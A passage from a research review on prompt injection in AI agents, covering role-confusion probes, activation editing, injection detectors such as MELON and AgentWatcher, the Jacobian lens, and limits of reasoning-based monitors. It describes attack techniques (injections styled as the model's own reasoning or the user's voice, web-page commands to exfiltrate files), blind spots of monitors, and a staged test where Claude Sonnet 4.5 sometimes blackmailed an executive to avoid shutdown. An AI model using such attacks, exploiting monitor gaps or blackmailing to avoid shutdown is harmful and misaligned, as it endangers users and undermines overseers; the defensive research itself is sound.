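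They think the more effective instruction benefited from its position before the student's answer, which it introduced as data. This is plausible because the mask lets only an instruction placed first affect how the model represents the answer. But the instructions also differed in wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position. It also measures protection by attention to the injected text, not by whether the grade changed. Given Ou's experiments, a drop in attention is weak evidence that the injected text has lost its influence.

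## Prompt-injection studies that look inside the model

An injected instruction is easier to study than the supplier's boast because following it means taking a specific action. If a web page tells an agent to send an email and the agent sends it, there is little doubt about the cause. Researchers can therefore compare a model's activations in runs where it followed the instruction with those in runs where it didn't. Several groups did this in 2026. Their results suggest that a model's activations can reflect the presence of an injected instruction, and sometimes represent it as a threat, whether or not the model follows it.

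### Measuring which role a text seems to have

Ye and colleagues built probes that estimate which role a model assigns to each token. They took ordinary web text, which doesn't sound like any particular role, and wrapped every passage in five different tags in turn: system, user, chain of thought, answer and tool. At each layer they trained a linear classifier to tell from a token's activation $h_t$ which tag surrounded it. The classifier assigns each role a probability, and the one for reasoning is

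$$\text{CoTness}(t)=P(\text{chain of thought}\mid h_t)$$

Userness and Toolness are the corresponding probabilities for user text and tool output.

They then applied the probes for gpt-oss-20b to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the answers. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85%, with a Userness of only 2%. The tags made almost no difference to the probe's output on this text, even though it had learned only from tags.

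Suppose, for example, that a reasoning tag moves a token's activation one unit forward along some direction, a user tag moves it one unit back, and the style of reasoning moves it five units forward. The probe, trained on neutral text, learns to classify positive values as reasoning. Text in the style of reasoning then scores 6 with a reasoning tag, 5 with no tag and 4 with a user tag, so the probe classifies all three as reasoning.

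The result from that single conversation also held in a larger test. Ye and colleagues relabeled the users' messages as tool output in 200 real conversations and tested four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. An agent faces the same situation when it reads a command on a web page. Userness remained between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%.

The experiments show that style can outweigh the tag along the same direction that the tag affects. But the paper's conclusion that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the model's internal representation is too strong. In the example above, the tag still makes a difference of two units, and a probe trained only on reasoning-style text might detect that difference.

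### From confusion to obedience

To find out whether role confusion affects behavior, Ye and colleagues tested attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. When they rewrote each attack to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the success rate across the models they tested fell from 61% to 10%. On the probe, the imitations had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rewritten versions.

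Style is a more likely explanation than the quality of the argument. The second version may have been less persuasive as an argument, but that seems to have mattered little, since absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%).

The second experiment is closer to the supplier's page example. An agent had to summarize a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. The researchers kept the aim of the command fixed and varied the text around it in 212 ways. They measured the Userness of the command alone as the model processed the page, before it began its response. In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

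Higher Userness also predicted success among attempts that imitated the same role, so the result isn't just a difference between types of attack. But it is still a correlation. The surrounding text might raise Userness and also make the agent more compliant in some other way. To show that the perceived role affects compliance, we would have to change it inside the model while keeping the text the same.

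Ye and colleagues also raise a possibility they didn't test. If the boundaries between roles are weak, an enthusiastic product page might make the model itself more enthusiastic and lead it to recommend a purchase. The supplier's boast could work this way without containing any instruction.

### Changing the role inside the model

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) edited activations directly, but first they needed a probe that could distinguish an instruction from the same words used as data. They wrote prompts in which a harmless command, such as a request to add two numbers, was either something to carry out or part of a note to summarize. The command appeared both with and without quotation marks. In the strictest test, they reversed the relationship between quotation marks and role after training, so a probe that had learned to look for quotation marks would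 have failed. The probe's AUROC was .924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and .918 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with .508 for a classifier that saw only features such as length and punctuation.

The direction they used for editing is the difference between the average activation for instructions and the average for data, scaled to length 1. Call it $d$. In a separate task, the model had to name the right tool for a request, either a weather service or a calculator. Yu and colleagues took the activation $h$ at the last prompt token of one request and replaced only its component along $d$ with the component from the other request's activation, $h^D$:

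$$h'=h+\big(d\cdot(h^D-h)\big)\,d$$

If $h$ is (3, 1), $h^D$ is (−1, 4) and $d$ is (1, 0), replacing the component of $h$ along $d$ with that of $h^D$ gives (−1, 1). The opposite edit replaces everything except that component and gives (3, 4). The table shows how often each edit changed the tool Qwen-2.5-7B chose in 100 pairs of requests.

| Layer edited | Whole activation replaced | Only the role component | Everything except the role component |
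|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

A probe could already decode the role in layers where exchanging this component changed none of the model's decisions. The same exchange a few layers later changed nearly all of them. A probe's high AUROC is therefore not enough to determine where an edit would work.

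It is less clear that the edit changed the perceived role. The weather request and the sum request are both genuine user instructions. If the direction encoded only role, the two activations should have had nearly equal components along it, and swapping those components should have had little effect. The effect was larger, so by layer 18 the direction must also encode which tool comes next. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the two requests differ in more than role.

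Their experiments on attacks add to this doubt. In 240 runs from AgentDojo's workplace-chat environment, injections succeeded 34.6% of the time. Editing along the role direction left the rate about the same. Editing along a different direction, computed from earlier runs in that environment where the model had obeyed or resisted injections, lowered it to 21.2%. But even these more specific directions transferred poorly. One cut the success rate of attacks through simple tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4% but barely affected attacks through chat messages or the agent's stored memory.

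### The layer study

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for the layers that determine whether a model gives in. They told five models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to act as a customer service agent for a fictional company, and then tried to make them abandon that role. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over all runs where the model had resisted. They then inserted this average into runs where the model had given in, and counted how often it now resisted.

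In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a probe could distinguish attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. The edit had little effect through layer 18, but at layer 24 it turned about 90% of the compliant runs into resistant ones. In the other models, the effect also peaked in roughly the last third of the layers, and the peak rates ranged from 77% to 92%.

On some prompts, the model complied in some runs and resisted in others, so the two could be compared with the text held fixed. For these prompts, inserting the average from resistant runs raised the resistance rate from 57% to 93%, while inserting the average from compliant runs left it nearly unchanged at 54%. A random change of the same size lowered the rate to 15%, so the increase was not just an effect of disturbing the model.

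Replacing only the output of layer 24's attention component changed 21.4% of runs, and so did replacing only the output of its feed-forward component. Most of the relevant information had already arrived from earlier layers. Wen and colleagues therefore describe the layer as a point of leverage rather than the place where the decision is computed.

The contrast between early and late layers is also partly due to how a transformer works. An edit to one position in an early layer leaves the rest of the prompt intact, so later layers can attend to the prompt again and restore what the edit removed. Near the end of the network, few layers are left to do this. Early edits could therefore fail even if the model uses the information in those layers, because it may use it at other positions.

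Yu and colleagues have some evidence that editing only the position where the model starts to write may not be enough to stop an attack if the unedited page remains available. They edited a single position in 96 attack runs, and 31.3% of the attacks succeeded with the edit at layer 20, compared with 54.2% at layer 24. The increase was concentrated in longer runs, where the rate rose from 38.6% to 84.1%. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 brought the overall rate down to 32.3%.

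The results are much weaker under conditions closer to an agent's work. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, the best edit changed only 21% of runs. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses just part of its network for each token, the best rate was 6%, compared with 4% for random changes. In agents that worked through several steps, the edit did no better than a random change at any layer, although a probe could detect the injection perfectly from the first layer onward. Simply using a more varied set of ordinary attacks lowered the peak rate to about 12%.

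Wen and colleagues suggest that reasoning models spread the decision over the tokens they generate. If so, a reasoning model decides less of its response before it starts writing than the main experiment implies, and its written reasoning is more likely to contain something useful to a monitor. The low rates don't prove this, since a poor inserted average can also make an edit fail.

### Five signals, two kinds of attack

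A detector can score well by flagging attacks that would have failed anyway. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, therefore tested five internal signals separately on successful and failed attacks. They ran 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Other models judged from the response whether the target had obeyed. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

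The first signal was Attention Tracker's focus score, the instruction's share of attention. The second was a version of Ye's role probe that measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system prompt. The third was a probe from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trained to tell whether an agent's latest tool result contains an injection. The fourth was PIShield, a probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones, and the fifth was the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations into words.

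The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each group of attacks from the same harmless prompts.

| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | .949 | .691 | .887 | .636 |
| Exposure probe | .873 | .812 | .855 | .615 |
| Role probe | .822 | .631 | .802 | .757 |
| Jacobian lens | .753 | .850 | .519 | .788 |
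| PIShield (presence probe) | .637 | .898 | .821 | .980 |

Attention Tracker and PIShield would rank about equally by overall AUROC on Qwen (.794 and .793), but Attention Tracker is much better at detecting attacks that succeed, and PIShield is much better at detecting attacks that fail. The overall score is an average weighted by how common each kind of attack is. Successful attacks make up 40% of the set, so Attention Tracker's overall score is $0.4\times.949+0.6\times.691\approx.794$.

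Gupta and Tembey suggest that there are two kinds of signal, one reflecting that the model has recognized something suspicious and the other that the untrusted text is influencing the response. An obvious attack may produce strong recognition and be easy to reject, while a subtler one may be harder to recognize and more effective.

The exposure probe doesn't fully fit this account. Dong and colleagues trained it to detect injections, much as PIShield's developers trained theirs, yet it is among the signals that favor successful attacks. A probe's score on new data may therefore track something other than what researchers trained it to detect.

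The successful and failed attacks are also different texts, which may differ in length, wording and type. Gupta and Tembey strengthened the set by replacing some failed attacks with successful variants, all built in the same way. These variants make up about 7% of the successful attacks on Qwen and 41% of those on Gemma, so a detector might be responding to their shared construction, especially on Gemma. Attention Tracker's high score also comes from prompts that clearly separate the task from the external content. Kawasaki and Lee found that it performed close to chance on AgentDojo's tool outputs.

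### Why noticing is not obeying

A model has to represent an instruction whether it follows it or deliberately refuses it, so a probe can find traces of the instruction in both cases. The cases differ in what the model does with that information later. An agent might process a command on the supplier's page, treat it as part of the text and continue with the employee's question. It might also classify the command as suspicious and carry it out anyway.

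In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two probes that use the focus scores of individual attention heads. One predicts whether the input contains an injection, and the other, trained only on attacks, predicts whether the model will follow it. The first probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. But Gupta and Tembey note that its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only .707, while the second probe averaged .953.

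Qin and colleagues also report that the two probes have nearly orthogonal weights and rely largely on different attention heads. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in Qwen3-8B the presence probe uses about 10 of more than a thousand heads and the outcome probe uses 100 to 300, so even two random selections would overlap very little. The difference between .707 and .953 is a better reason to treat the two events as separate.

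A defense that ignores this distinction can refuse requests unnecessarily. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B had to classify the sentiment of texts that contained injections. With the weakest task instructions, it resisted 322 of 500 attacks without a defense. A defense that rejects every detected injection would have refused all 322 requests, although the model would have completed them correctly. Rejecting an input only when both probes flagged it cut these unnecessary refusals to 12.4%, and 1.6% of all attacks then succeeded.

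Models seem to learn to recognize injections earlier in training than they learn to resist them. Wen and colleagues compared the finished Qwen3-4B with a version that had only been pretrained. In both, a probe at the first layer perfectly separated injections from ordinary questions, but the pretrained version complied with 65% of the attacks and the finished model with 28%.

Dong and colleagues found much the same in agents. Their exposure probe reads the activation just before the model begins its turn. They tested it on eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, using tasks, attacks and system prompts that weren't in the probe's training data. Its best AUROC for each model was between .934 and .979. They also tested the pretrained-only versions of two of the models, where probes reached .964 and .945.

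The signal is strongest before the visible reasoning, so a defender who waits for the model to act has less information to work with. In Qwen3-8B, the best probe near the start of the model's turn had an AUROC of .980, compared with .935 for the best probe after the reasoning and .794 for the best one after the tool call. Dong and colleagues chose the best layer using the same test data, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

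Dong and colleagues also collected 500 runs in which Qwen3-8B obeyed an attack that had been revised repeatedly until it worked. The probe still identified the turns with injected content almost perfectly (AUROC .999), so the signal it detected did not stop the model from obeying.

The signal's meaning within the model is harder to determine. Dong and colleagues wrote 128 candidate descriptions, such as that a tool output contains a directive about how to respond. They presented each one to the model as a two-option question at the start of its reasoning and checked whether the probabilities of the two options tracked the probe's score. The general description, that a risk of prompt injection is present, never ranked first. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the description of a directive in a tool output, which doesn't necessarily imply suspicion.

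In the three models that resisted attacks best, the top description was about injected instructions influencing the model's next step. Attacks on those three succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 13.6% for the other five. Noticing an injection might help when it is connected to planning, but eight models are too few to establish that.

### What the reasoning reveals about an injection

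Dong and colleagues then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned what the probe had detected. They took 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had raised an alarm. GPT-5.4 sorted each turn into one of three classes based on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and tool call.

In 298 turns (47.0%), the model named the risk in its reasoning but did not defend against it effectively. This class includes turns in which the model carried out or prepared the attacker's task, but it is defined more broadly. In 196 turns (30.9%), the model never discussed the risk in its reasoning, and 26 of these turns had no reasoning at all. In the remaining 140 turns (22.1%), the model explicitly decided against the injected task and acted safely.

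Many turns in the first two classes came from runs in which the attack ultimately failed, so their combined 78% share is not the rate of successful attacks. Of the 140 safe turns, 92.9% came from failed attacks, and those safe turns made up 47.8% of all turns from failed attacks. That implies about 272 turns from failed attacks, roughly 142 of which the judge had placed in the first two classes. A model can leave an injection unmentioned and not act on it, or make a bad start and not finish the attacker's task.

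The reasoning mentioned the risk in both the 47.0% and the 22.1%, so a monitor could detect an injection from the text alone in about 69% of the turns. In the larger group, however, the model went on to do what the attacker wanted. A monitor that took the mention as a sign that the model was handling the risk would approve those turns, so a mention is a reason to check the next action.

A monitor that reads only the chain of thought can't catch the other 30.9%, however capable it is. One that also reads the tool output might find the injected instruction there, and one that sees the tool call might notice that the user never asked for that call. Dong and colleagues selected only turns that the probe had flagged, so the sample can't show how many injections the probe would miss and the reasoning wouldn't reveal.

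Written reasoning can help a model act on what it has detected. Whenever the probe raised an alarm, Dong and colleagues began the model's reasoning with a short warning about untrusted content, and did the same for the next three turns. On a difficult set of attacks, the success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. Adding the warning to every turn reduced the rate about as much, to 3.6%, but the model then completed only 54.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1% when the probe triggered the warning. The protection therefore came mainly from the warning, and the probe limited the loss on ordinary tasks.

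Dong and colleagues found that this defense failed in 108 of 4,260 runs of Qwen3-8B. In one failed run, the user had asked for a good French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. The reasoning began with the warning, compared the restaurants and chose one. The model then used the email tool to write to an address the user had never mentioned. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have seen a sensible answer and missed the email, which was plainly visible in the tool call.

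Checking actions works in that case because the email had nothing to do with the request. It would help much less with the supplier's boast, since approving the supplier is one of the answers the employee asked the agent to consider.

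## Monitors that read inputs and activations in deployed systems

In the restaurant example, a monitor that saw the tool call would still have had to judge whether the user wanted the email. A company that runs an agent can base such judgments on more than the written reasoning. It has the full input and the proposed action, so it can rerun a step with part of the input removed or trace the action back to particular passages. If it can also access the model's internals, it can read the activations.

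### Running a step again without the request

An agent's next action normally depends on what the user asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that this changes when an injection succeeds, because the agent would then do much the same thing whatever the user had asked. If $T$ is the user's task, $O$ the tool outputs so far and $A$ the next action, a successful attack means roughly that

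$$P(A\mid T,O)\approx P(A\mid O)$$

MELON checks whether tool outputs, rather than the user's request, lead to a tool call by running each step twice. The original run gets the whole input. The masked run gets the tool outputs, but a neutral task replaces the user's request, such as summarizing the content and carrying out any instructions in it. An embedding model turns a short description of each tool call into a vector. If a call in the original run has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any call the masked run has made so far, MELON stops the agent before the call takes effect.

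Suppose the supplier's page contains an instruction to email a file to an outside address. The masked run has no other task, so it proposes the email. If the original run proposes the same email, the two calls match and MELON stops the agent. If the original run ignores the instruction and looks up the delivery policy, the calls don't match, and the agent continues the user's task despite the failed injection.

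The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with closed models. It roughly doubles the cost of model calls, but the two runs can happen in parallel, which limits the delay. Zhu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with 629 attack cases and four types of attack. The attack figures are averages over the four types.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, MELON | Ordinary tasks completed, no defense | Ordinary tasks completed, MELON |
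|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

MELON stopped nearly all of the attacks, but the agents completed 7 to 12 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. With GPT-4o, it raised a false alarm on nine of 97 tasks, or 9.3%. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real security risks. Treating them as risks is reasonable for some companies, but a user who wants the to-do list done will still see the alarm as a mistake. The nine false alarms also can't explain the whole loss of 12 tasks, though ordinary variation between runs may account for the rest.

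Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the tool output for malicious instructions. This detector raised no false alarms on the ordinary tasks and let only 1.3% of attacks on the GPT-4o agent succeed. But under attack, the agent completed only 20.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 58.8% with MELON, because the detector also stopped the agent when the attack would have failed.

MELON mainly misses attacks that work through the text of the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. These made up 48 of the 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined. MELON can't detect them because it compares only the tool calls from its two runs. When Zhu and colleagues compared the text as well, the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.3%, because the replies differed in wording even when the tool calls matched.

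The supplier's boast falls into this gap because it affects a verdict. A more basic problem is that MELON tests for something different from the cue experiments. Those experiments remove the cue and keep the request, which shows what the model would have done without the cue. MELON removes the request and keeps the page to test whether the page alone is enough to produce the action. A boast has no effect by itself, since it matters only when someone has asked about the supplier.

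Zhu and colleagues describe a version with a mathematical guarantee, which averages the similarity over $n$ masked runs with different neutral tasks. If the average for real attacks is $\mu$ and the alarm threshold is $\theta$, the chance of missing an attack is at most

$$e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}$$

With $\mu=0.7$, $\theta=0.5$ and 100 runs, the bound is about 0.0003. It assumes the runs' errors are independent, but the same model reads the same page 100 times, so its errors are likely to coincide. An attack that makes no tool call also gives the runs nothing to match. And a hundred extra runs per step would take too much compute for most uses.

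### Tracing an action to passages

Before anyone can run the agent without the boast, they have to identify it as the passage to remove. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights to narrow the search, much as AttnTrace does, and then has a second model read the passages it finds.

AgentWatcher feeds the user's task, the tool outputs and the agent's proposed action into an open model, by default Llama-3.1-8B. It scores each token of the tool outputs by the average attention it gets from the action. It then keeps the run of 10 tokens with the highest average score, plus the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, since much of an instruction may score low. AgentWatcher repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap, 630 tokens in all.

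A monitor model with 4 billion parameters then reads these passages along with the task and the action. It applies written rules for what counts as an injection, such as text that asks for sensitive information or for work beyond the user's task. Other rules exempt harmless instructions, such as those the agent needs to do what the user asked. The monitor gives a short explanation and, if it finds an injection, quotes it.

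AgentWatcher takes attention weights from a separate model, so the agent can be a closed model. Wang and colleagues tested seven agent models on AgentDojo, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 6% to 48% of the time, depending on the model and the attack. With AgentWatcher, they succeeded at most 1% of the time, and the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell by 1 to 4 percentage points. That drop is smaller than MELON's, though it measures false alarms only indirectly.

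A check takes about 8 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend running it only before risky actions, such as executing shell commands or using credentials. A purchasing agent might trigger it before sending a payment but not before recommending a supplier, so a boast could affect the recommendation without any check.

Most of the protection comes from a model that reads the input with clear rules, and the tracing step contributes less than the design suggests. When Wang and colleagues gave the monitor the full tool outputs instead of the selected passages, attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded at most 1% of the time. Tracing gives the monitor less to read and helps somewhat with long inputs. On six sets of long documents, the highest attack success rate was 10% without tracing and 6% with it.

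An alarm shows that a suspicious passage was present and received attention, but not that the passage changed the agent's action. Under its rules, the monitor must report an injection even if the agent completed the user's task correctly. In one of the paper's examples, it flags an instruction to send money although the agent had only looked up a date.

A company can write its own rules, and Wang and colleagues suggest one against text that tries to promote a product. Such a rule could flag the supplier's boast, but it would also flag most commercial web pages, because companies routinely praise themselves. The flags would not show which boasts had changed a verdict.

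### Translating activations into words

Neither of these methods shows how the model interpreted a passage. Most probes detect only the property researchers trained them to detect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which instead gives a list of words for any activation and needs no training on labeled examples.

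The method asks which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. A small change to an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ changes the activations in the final layer, at the same position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

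The averaging is meant to remove whatever is particular to one prompt. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last step, which normalizes the vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to score every token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

For a small example without the normalization, let

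$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Jh=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

If the first number is the score for "safe" and the second is the score for "fake", the lens ranks "fake" first. Reading $h$ directly, without the matrix, would give both words the same score.

In one test, a user told a Claude model that they had taken Tylenol and were free of pain. Partway through the message, before the user had asked for anything, the lens's top words were "safely", "safe" and "maximum" if the dose was 1,000 milligrams, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose. The lens had picked up the model's assessment during prefill, before the model had written any reasoning.

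During a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the tester returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. In its reply, the model ignored these results and described made-up progress instead. The top words read from the model's activations at a position inside the false results included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The reply did not show that the model had classified the results as an attack.

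Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this recognition led the model to leave the results out. That is plausible, but they report no test that reran the case with the recognition removed. They did run such a test on a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs with its activations unchanged, but in 13 when Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 such words. The model's impression that the scenario was staged therefore contributed to its good behavior.

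### Cost and accuracy of the lens

Unlike MELON and AgentWatcher, the lens requires access to the agent model's own activations, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. Hugging Face's *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-to-use matrices for some open models.

The blog post *Anthropic's J-Lens* measures the cost on GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers. Computing the matrices from 100 prompts took 40 minutes on one chip, and more prompts improved them little. After that, the cost depends on how many words a monitor watches. For $C$ words in $K$ of a model's $L$ layers, with activations of $d$ numbers, the extra computation per token is roughly this share of the model's normal work:

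$$\frac{CK}{12\,L\,d}$$

Scoring 1,000 words in five layers adds 1.7% overhead, while scoring the full vocabulary in those layers would add about 90%. A monitor that runs all the time therefore needs a list of words chosen in advance, and a list meant to catch attacks might include "fake" but not "reputable".

The post also warns against applying the softmax to the watched words alone. Their shares would always add up to 1, so even a question about the weather would seem to evoke some of them strongly. The raw scores avoid this problem.

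Gurnee and colleagues support the lens mostly with case studies and causal tests, which don't measure the rate of false alarms in ordinary use. Gupta and Tembey come closer to measuring it. In their comparison, a detector built on the lens reached an overall AUROC of .811 on Qwen and .711 on Gemma. The detector used activations from the response as well as the prompt, so it couldn't have blocked an attack before the model began to write.

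The lens may also work less well on small models. On GPT-2 medium, the original version predicted the next word less accurately than an older method that skips the Jacobian, until the post's author adjusted the matrix. *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, is more favorable. It concludes that the method is clearly finding something significant inside models, but cautions against reading too much into explanations that came after the results.

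The lens's most important limitation for detecting unmentioned influences is that a model can use information the lens never shows. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a past-tense passage and asked it to predict the next word. The model correctly chose a past-tense word, so it had information about the tense, but "past" didn't appear among the lens's top words at any point in the passage. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place.

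The supplier's boast could act the same way. A word like "trusted" may appear in the list if the agent deliberately weighs the supplier's reputation, but there may be no such word if the boast only makes each clause look slightly better. Even when "trusted" and "approve" both appear, the list doesn't show whether one led to the other.

Other tools turn activations into whole sentences, which can express relations that a list of words can't. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one trained to produce text from which the original activation can be rebuilt. But Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods need much more compute and are more likely to produce statements with no basis in the activation.

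### What developers report about production

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that some of the monitors Anthropic runs in production use tools that translate activations into text. The interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Lindsey attributes the interest in these monitors to the declining value of written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest a similar improvement. Activation monitors would matter most for influences that such models no longer write down. Their readings are also hardest to verify in those cases, because there is no written account to compare them with.

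Lindsey's account is good evidence that activation monitoring is practical at a large company, but it doesn't measure how much the monitors catch. Counting and reviewing alarms doesn't reveal the influences the monitors missed. If real problems are rare, most alarms may be false, and a fluent description of the model's supposed thoughts could make a false alarm look convincing.

### What a record of real use cannot show

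In ordinary use, a model runs each request once, with all of its input. Suppose a company's records show that its agent approved 63% of the suppliers whose pages contained a boast and 38% of the others. The boasts might have caused the difference, or the suppliers that boast might be larger companies with better delivery terms, which the agent would have approved anyway. Alarms from a monitor don't settle this, because they don't show what the agent would have decided without the boast.

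The company could take one approved request, delete the boast and run it again. If the agent now rejects the supplier, the boast may have caused the original approval, or the verdict may have changed by chance. If the true approval rates for that request were 63% with the boast and 38% without it, the company would need about 30 runs of each version for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. Even then, as in the cue experiments, the result wouldn't show whether the boast caused the approval in the original run.

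Replaying a long task is harder. The company can reuse the stored tool outputs, which also keeps the agent from sending an email or a payment twice. But without the boast, the agent may open a different page, and the record contains no output for that call. The live page may have changed since the original run.

A company could instead remove promotional lines from a random half of the pages before the agent reads them. Random assignment would make better delivery terms about equally common in both halves, so the difference in approval rates would estimate the lines' average effect.

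## How far the comparison with human attention holds

The human experiments suggested four questions about the supplier's boast: whether its appearance or position leads the model to give it more weight, whether the task limits its effect, whether training has made the model susceptible to it, and whether the visible reasoning leaves it out. Experiments on models answer the last question best. For the other three, the closest experiments usually test something slightly different from what psychologists tested in people.

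### Salience

Surface features affect what language models do with text. In the role confusion experiments, a command on a web page succeeded far more often when the words around it made it sound as if it came from the user, and some smaller models use a passage better at one end of the prompt than in the middle. Neither effect is quite salience as Itti, Koch and Niebur model it, in which an item is salient because it differs from its surroundings. A command that sounds like the user works because it resembles something the language model has learned.

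Pictures allow a closer comparison because many language models now accept images and can search the same displays as people. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, asked 1,250 people and three of Google's smaller models whether a display of 4 to 256 items contained a solid yellow square (or a cube, in three-dimensional scenes). When the target was the only yellow item, the models erred less than 5% of the time at every display size. When they had to combine color with shape or texture, their error rates rose with the number of items and reached 40% to 50% in the hardest conditions. Conditions that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too, with a rank correlation of .82 between their error rates across 18 conditions.

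Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. The model named the right quarter of the image 85% of the time when the target digit had a unique color, however many other digits there were, but it did worse in crowded displays when it had to find the target by its shape.

This resembles the pop-out effect in people, but it provides little evidence about capture because the distinctive item was also the target. A test of capture would need an odd-colored item that is irrelevant to the question. GPT-4o can also miss things that stand out to people. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), it scored only 47.6% on a benchmark of unusual items, such as a large circle among small ones. Finding a known target may be easier than noticing that something is odd.

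The same change to a display can also affect people and models in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues used one display that mixed yellow circles with blue squares, and another that added blue circles. With 128 items, the second display contains only 42 yellow circles instead of 64. It was easier for people, probably because they ignored everything blue, but harder for the models.

*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) counts reasoning tokens because models have no reaction time. When color alone identified the target, GPT-5.5 wrote about as much for 32 items as for four. When it had to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts, it wrote about five more tokens for each added item. People need more time per item when the target is absent than when it is present (25.7 milliseconds against 9.2 in the data Wick used). GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens per item when the target was absent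 (2.9 against 5.0). Wick takes this as a sign that models don't search the display item by item.

The reversal may depend on the display. When all the letters were black, GPT-5.5 used 12.5 tokens per item when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present, a ratio of 3.3, which is close to the human ratio of 2.8. Claude Opus 4.8 used only three or four tokens on the same black letters and was right every time, so a monitor would have no search to read.

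### The task as a goal

The most direct test of how a task affects what a model reports is *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026), which follows the logic of the gorilla experiments. The study used 64 short radiology scenarios, each pairing one of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with one of eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that presses on the lung and heart). Four models received every scenario with each of three instructions: to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, to report the nodule and nothing else, or to report all clinically significant findings. The table shows how often they reported the dangerous finding.

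| Model | Work-up of the nodule | Nodule and nothing else | All significant findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

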